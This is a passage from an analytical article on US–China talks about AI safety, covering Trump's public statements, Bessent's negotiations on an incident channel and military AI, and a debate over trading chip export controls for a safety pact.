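| Exchange of testing methods | No | Expected by Bessent |
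| Sharing alignment techniques | No | Not proposed by either government in these talks |
| Verified limits | No | Not proposed by either government in these talks |

In one respect this is more than Biden obtained, because his officials never agreed on an incident channel with China. But under Biden, both governments published a sentence on nuclear weapons. Trump's officials have described a broader rule for military AI, but China has not confirmed any wording for it.

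### Trump's public words

While his Treasury secretary was negotiating, Trump took a very different position in public. In the weeks before the Washington summit, he dismissed fears that AI could destroy humanity as a "sick conspiracy" to help China in the AI race. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology.

Two days later, on the morning of his summit with Xi, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". He added, "That is China's position also," and "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. In their meeting that day, Xi also proposed that the two countries work together to guard against its misuse.

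The Justice Department can prosecute an American company whose system causes harm, but it has little power over a lab in Hangzhou. To learn about a failure there, the United States would need something like the channel Bessent was negotiating.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, offered a way to reconcile the two positions. According to Stan, he wrote on X that the United States was committed to dialogue, but that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The September texts fit this view well, because an exchange of views and a warning line do not give any international body power over American companies or require those companies to slow down. Trump could therefore accept both and still reject global control.

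It fits what Trump said in November less well. A joint guardrail would presumably restrict something, and a rule about military decisions would restrict the American armed forces. In September, he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Either he had become more willing by November, or he was using a stronger word for the same modest talks.

Domestic politics may have played a part. Trump had told his supporters that AI safety was a plot to help China, so he had a reason to play down talks with China on the subject before the midterm elections in early November. His remark about joint guardrails came after the vote. But the White House had made the dialogue and the channel public more than a month before the vote, which suggests that Trump was not trying very hard to hide them.

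Trump may also have wanted to avoid looking keen. According to Roytburg, looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September. If Trump had said he badly needed an agreement on AI, Xi could have asked for chips in return. But no official has said this was his strategy, and Trump has disliked regulation so consistently that he probably meant what he said.

Kratsios's distinction seems to explain September best. The November claims are harder to interpret because American officials have several times described Xi as sharing a view that China did not put in writing. The White House said Xi had accepted the term "super intelligence", but China's text the next day used "AI". Trump said China also wanted to leave AI where it was, but Xi then asked for joint work against misuse. Bessent's military agreement may prove firmer, but these discrepancies are a reason to wait for a Chinese text.

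### Trading chips for safety

China's list of results from September does not mention chips, so Xi apparently left Washington without a public promise to loosen the chip controls. Sebastian Mallaby, a writer at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the United States should be willing to loosen them in return for an AI safety pact. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment opposes such a trade and proposes "safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own AI safer for its own reasons while the two compare what they learn.

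The case for a trade is that China would want something in return for accepting limits while it is behind, and chips are one of the few things the United States could offer. The offer may also lose value over time. If Amodei is right that chip controls can slow China for only a few years, the United States would get more for loosening them now than in 2035.

Sheehan objects that a government which treats safety as a concession will do the work half-heartedly. His objection is strongest where the quality of the work is hard to check. Suppose China promised to test every frontier model for its ability to help design pathogens, and the United States supplied chips in return. A Chinese regulator who saw the tests only as a way to get chips could let companies run short, easy ones and report that every model had passed. American officials would struggle to detect this from outside, while the chips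 made Chinese models more capable.

Safety in parallel avoids this problem because neither country trades anything for the other's safety work. China would test AI models for pathogen skills because an epidemic could kill Chinese people, and if it tested badly, the United States would not have given up any chips. The approach resembles the 2024 nuclear statement, in which each government announced a restraint that it probably favoured anyway. The September texts also suit this approach, since a dialogue lets the two countries compare methods and an incident channel lets them learn from each other's failures.

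Parallel work helps much less when a country gains by being less careful than its rival. A Chinese company might want to avoid losing control of its models and still refuse to wait 60 days before using a new one for research, because an American company could use those 60 days to get ahead. Each government might accept the delay only if the other did too, which requires a bargain and a way to check compliance. Mallaby and Sheehan therefore disagree partly because they are considering different goals. Parallel work could improve testing and safeguards against misuse, while a joint slowdown would probably need something like Mallaby's trade.

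In such a trade, China could break its promise more easily than the United States could take back its chips. If the United States shipped 100,000 chips a quarter in return for a limit on training, and China broke the limit after three shipments, China would keep 300,000 chips. Renting China the same computing power through American cloud companies would be safer for the United States, because the companies could cut off access. But China might not accept a permanent limit in return for a service that Washington could withdraw at any time.

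American policy was moving away from both options by November. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. The best chip that China could still buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, and Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of them because China was trying to build its own. He has an interest in making the policy look sound, but if he is right, offering more H200s would not win many concessions from Xi. Newer chips might, but Congress is trying to ban those.

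Xi still met Trump after the new restrictions and called for coordination on safety, much as he had agreed to AI talks with Biden soon after the October 2023 controls. This supports Sheehan's view that the United States does not have to make concessions to get basic cooperation. It doesn't show whether China would accept an exchange of testing methods or a limit on training without concessions, because neither government has publicly made that offer.

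Bessent said in his CNBC interview that competition over AI would not affect the understanding on military decisions. Trump and Xi were next due to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariff cuts and the trade truce still unsettled. If Trump offers chips there, his earlier deals suggest that he will ask for minerals or money before he asks for a safety commitment.
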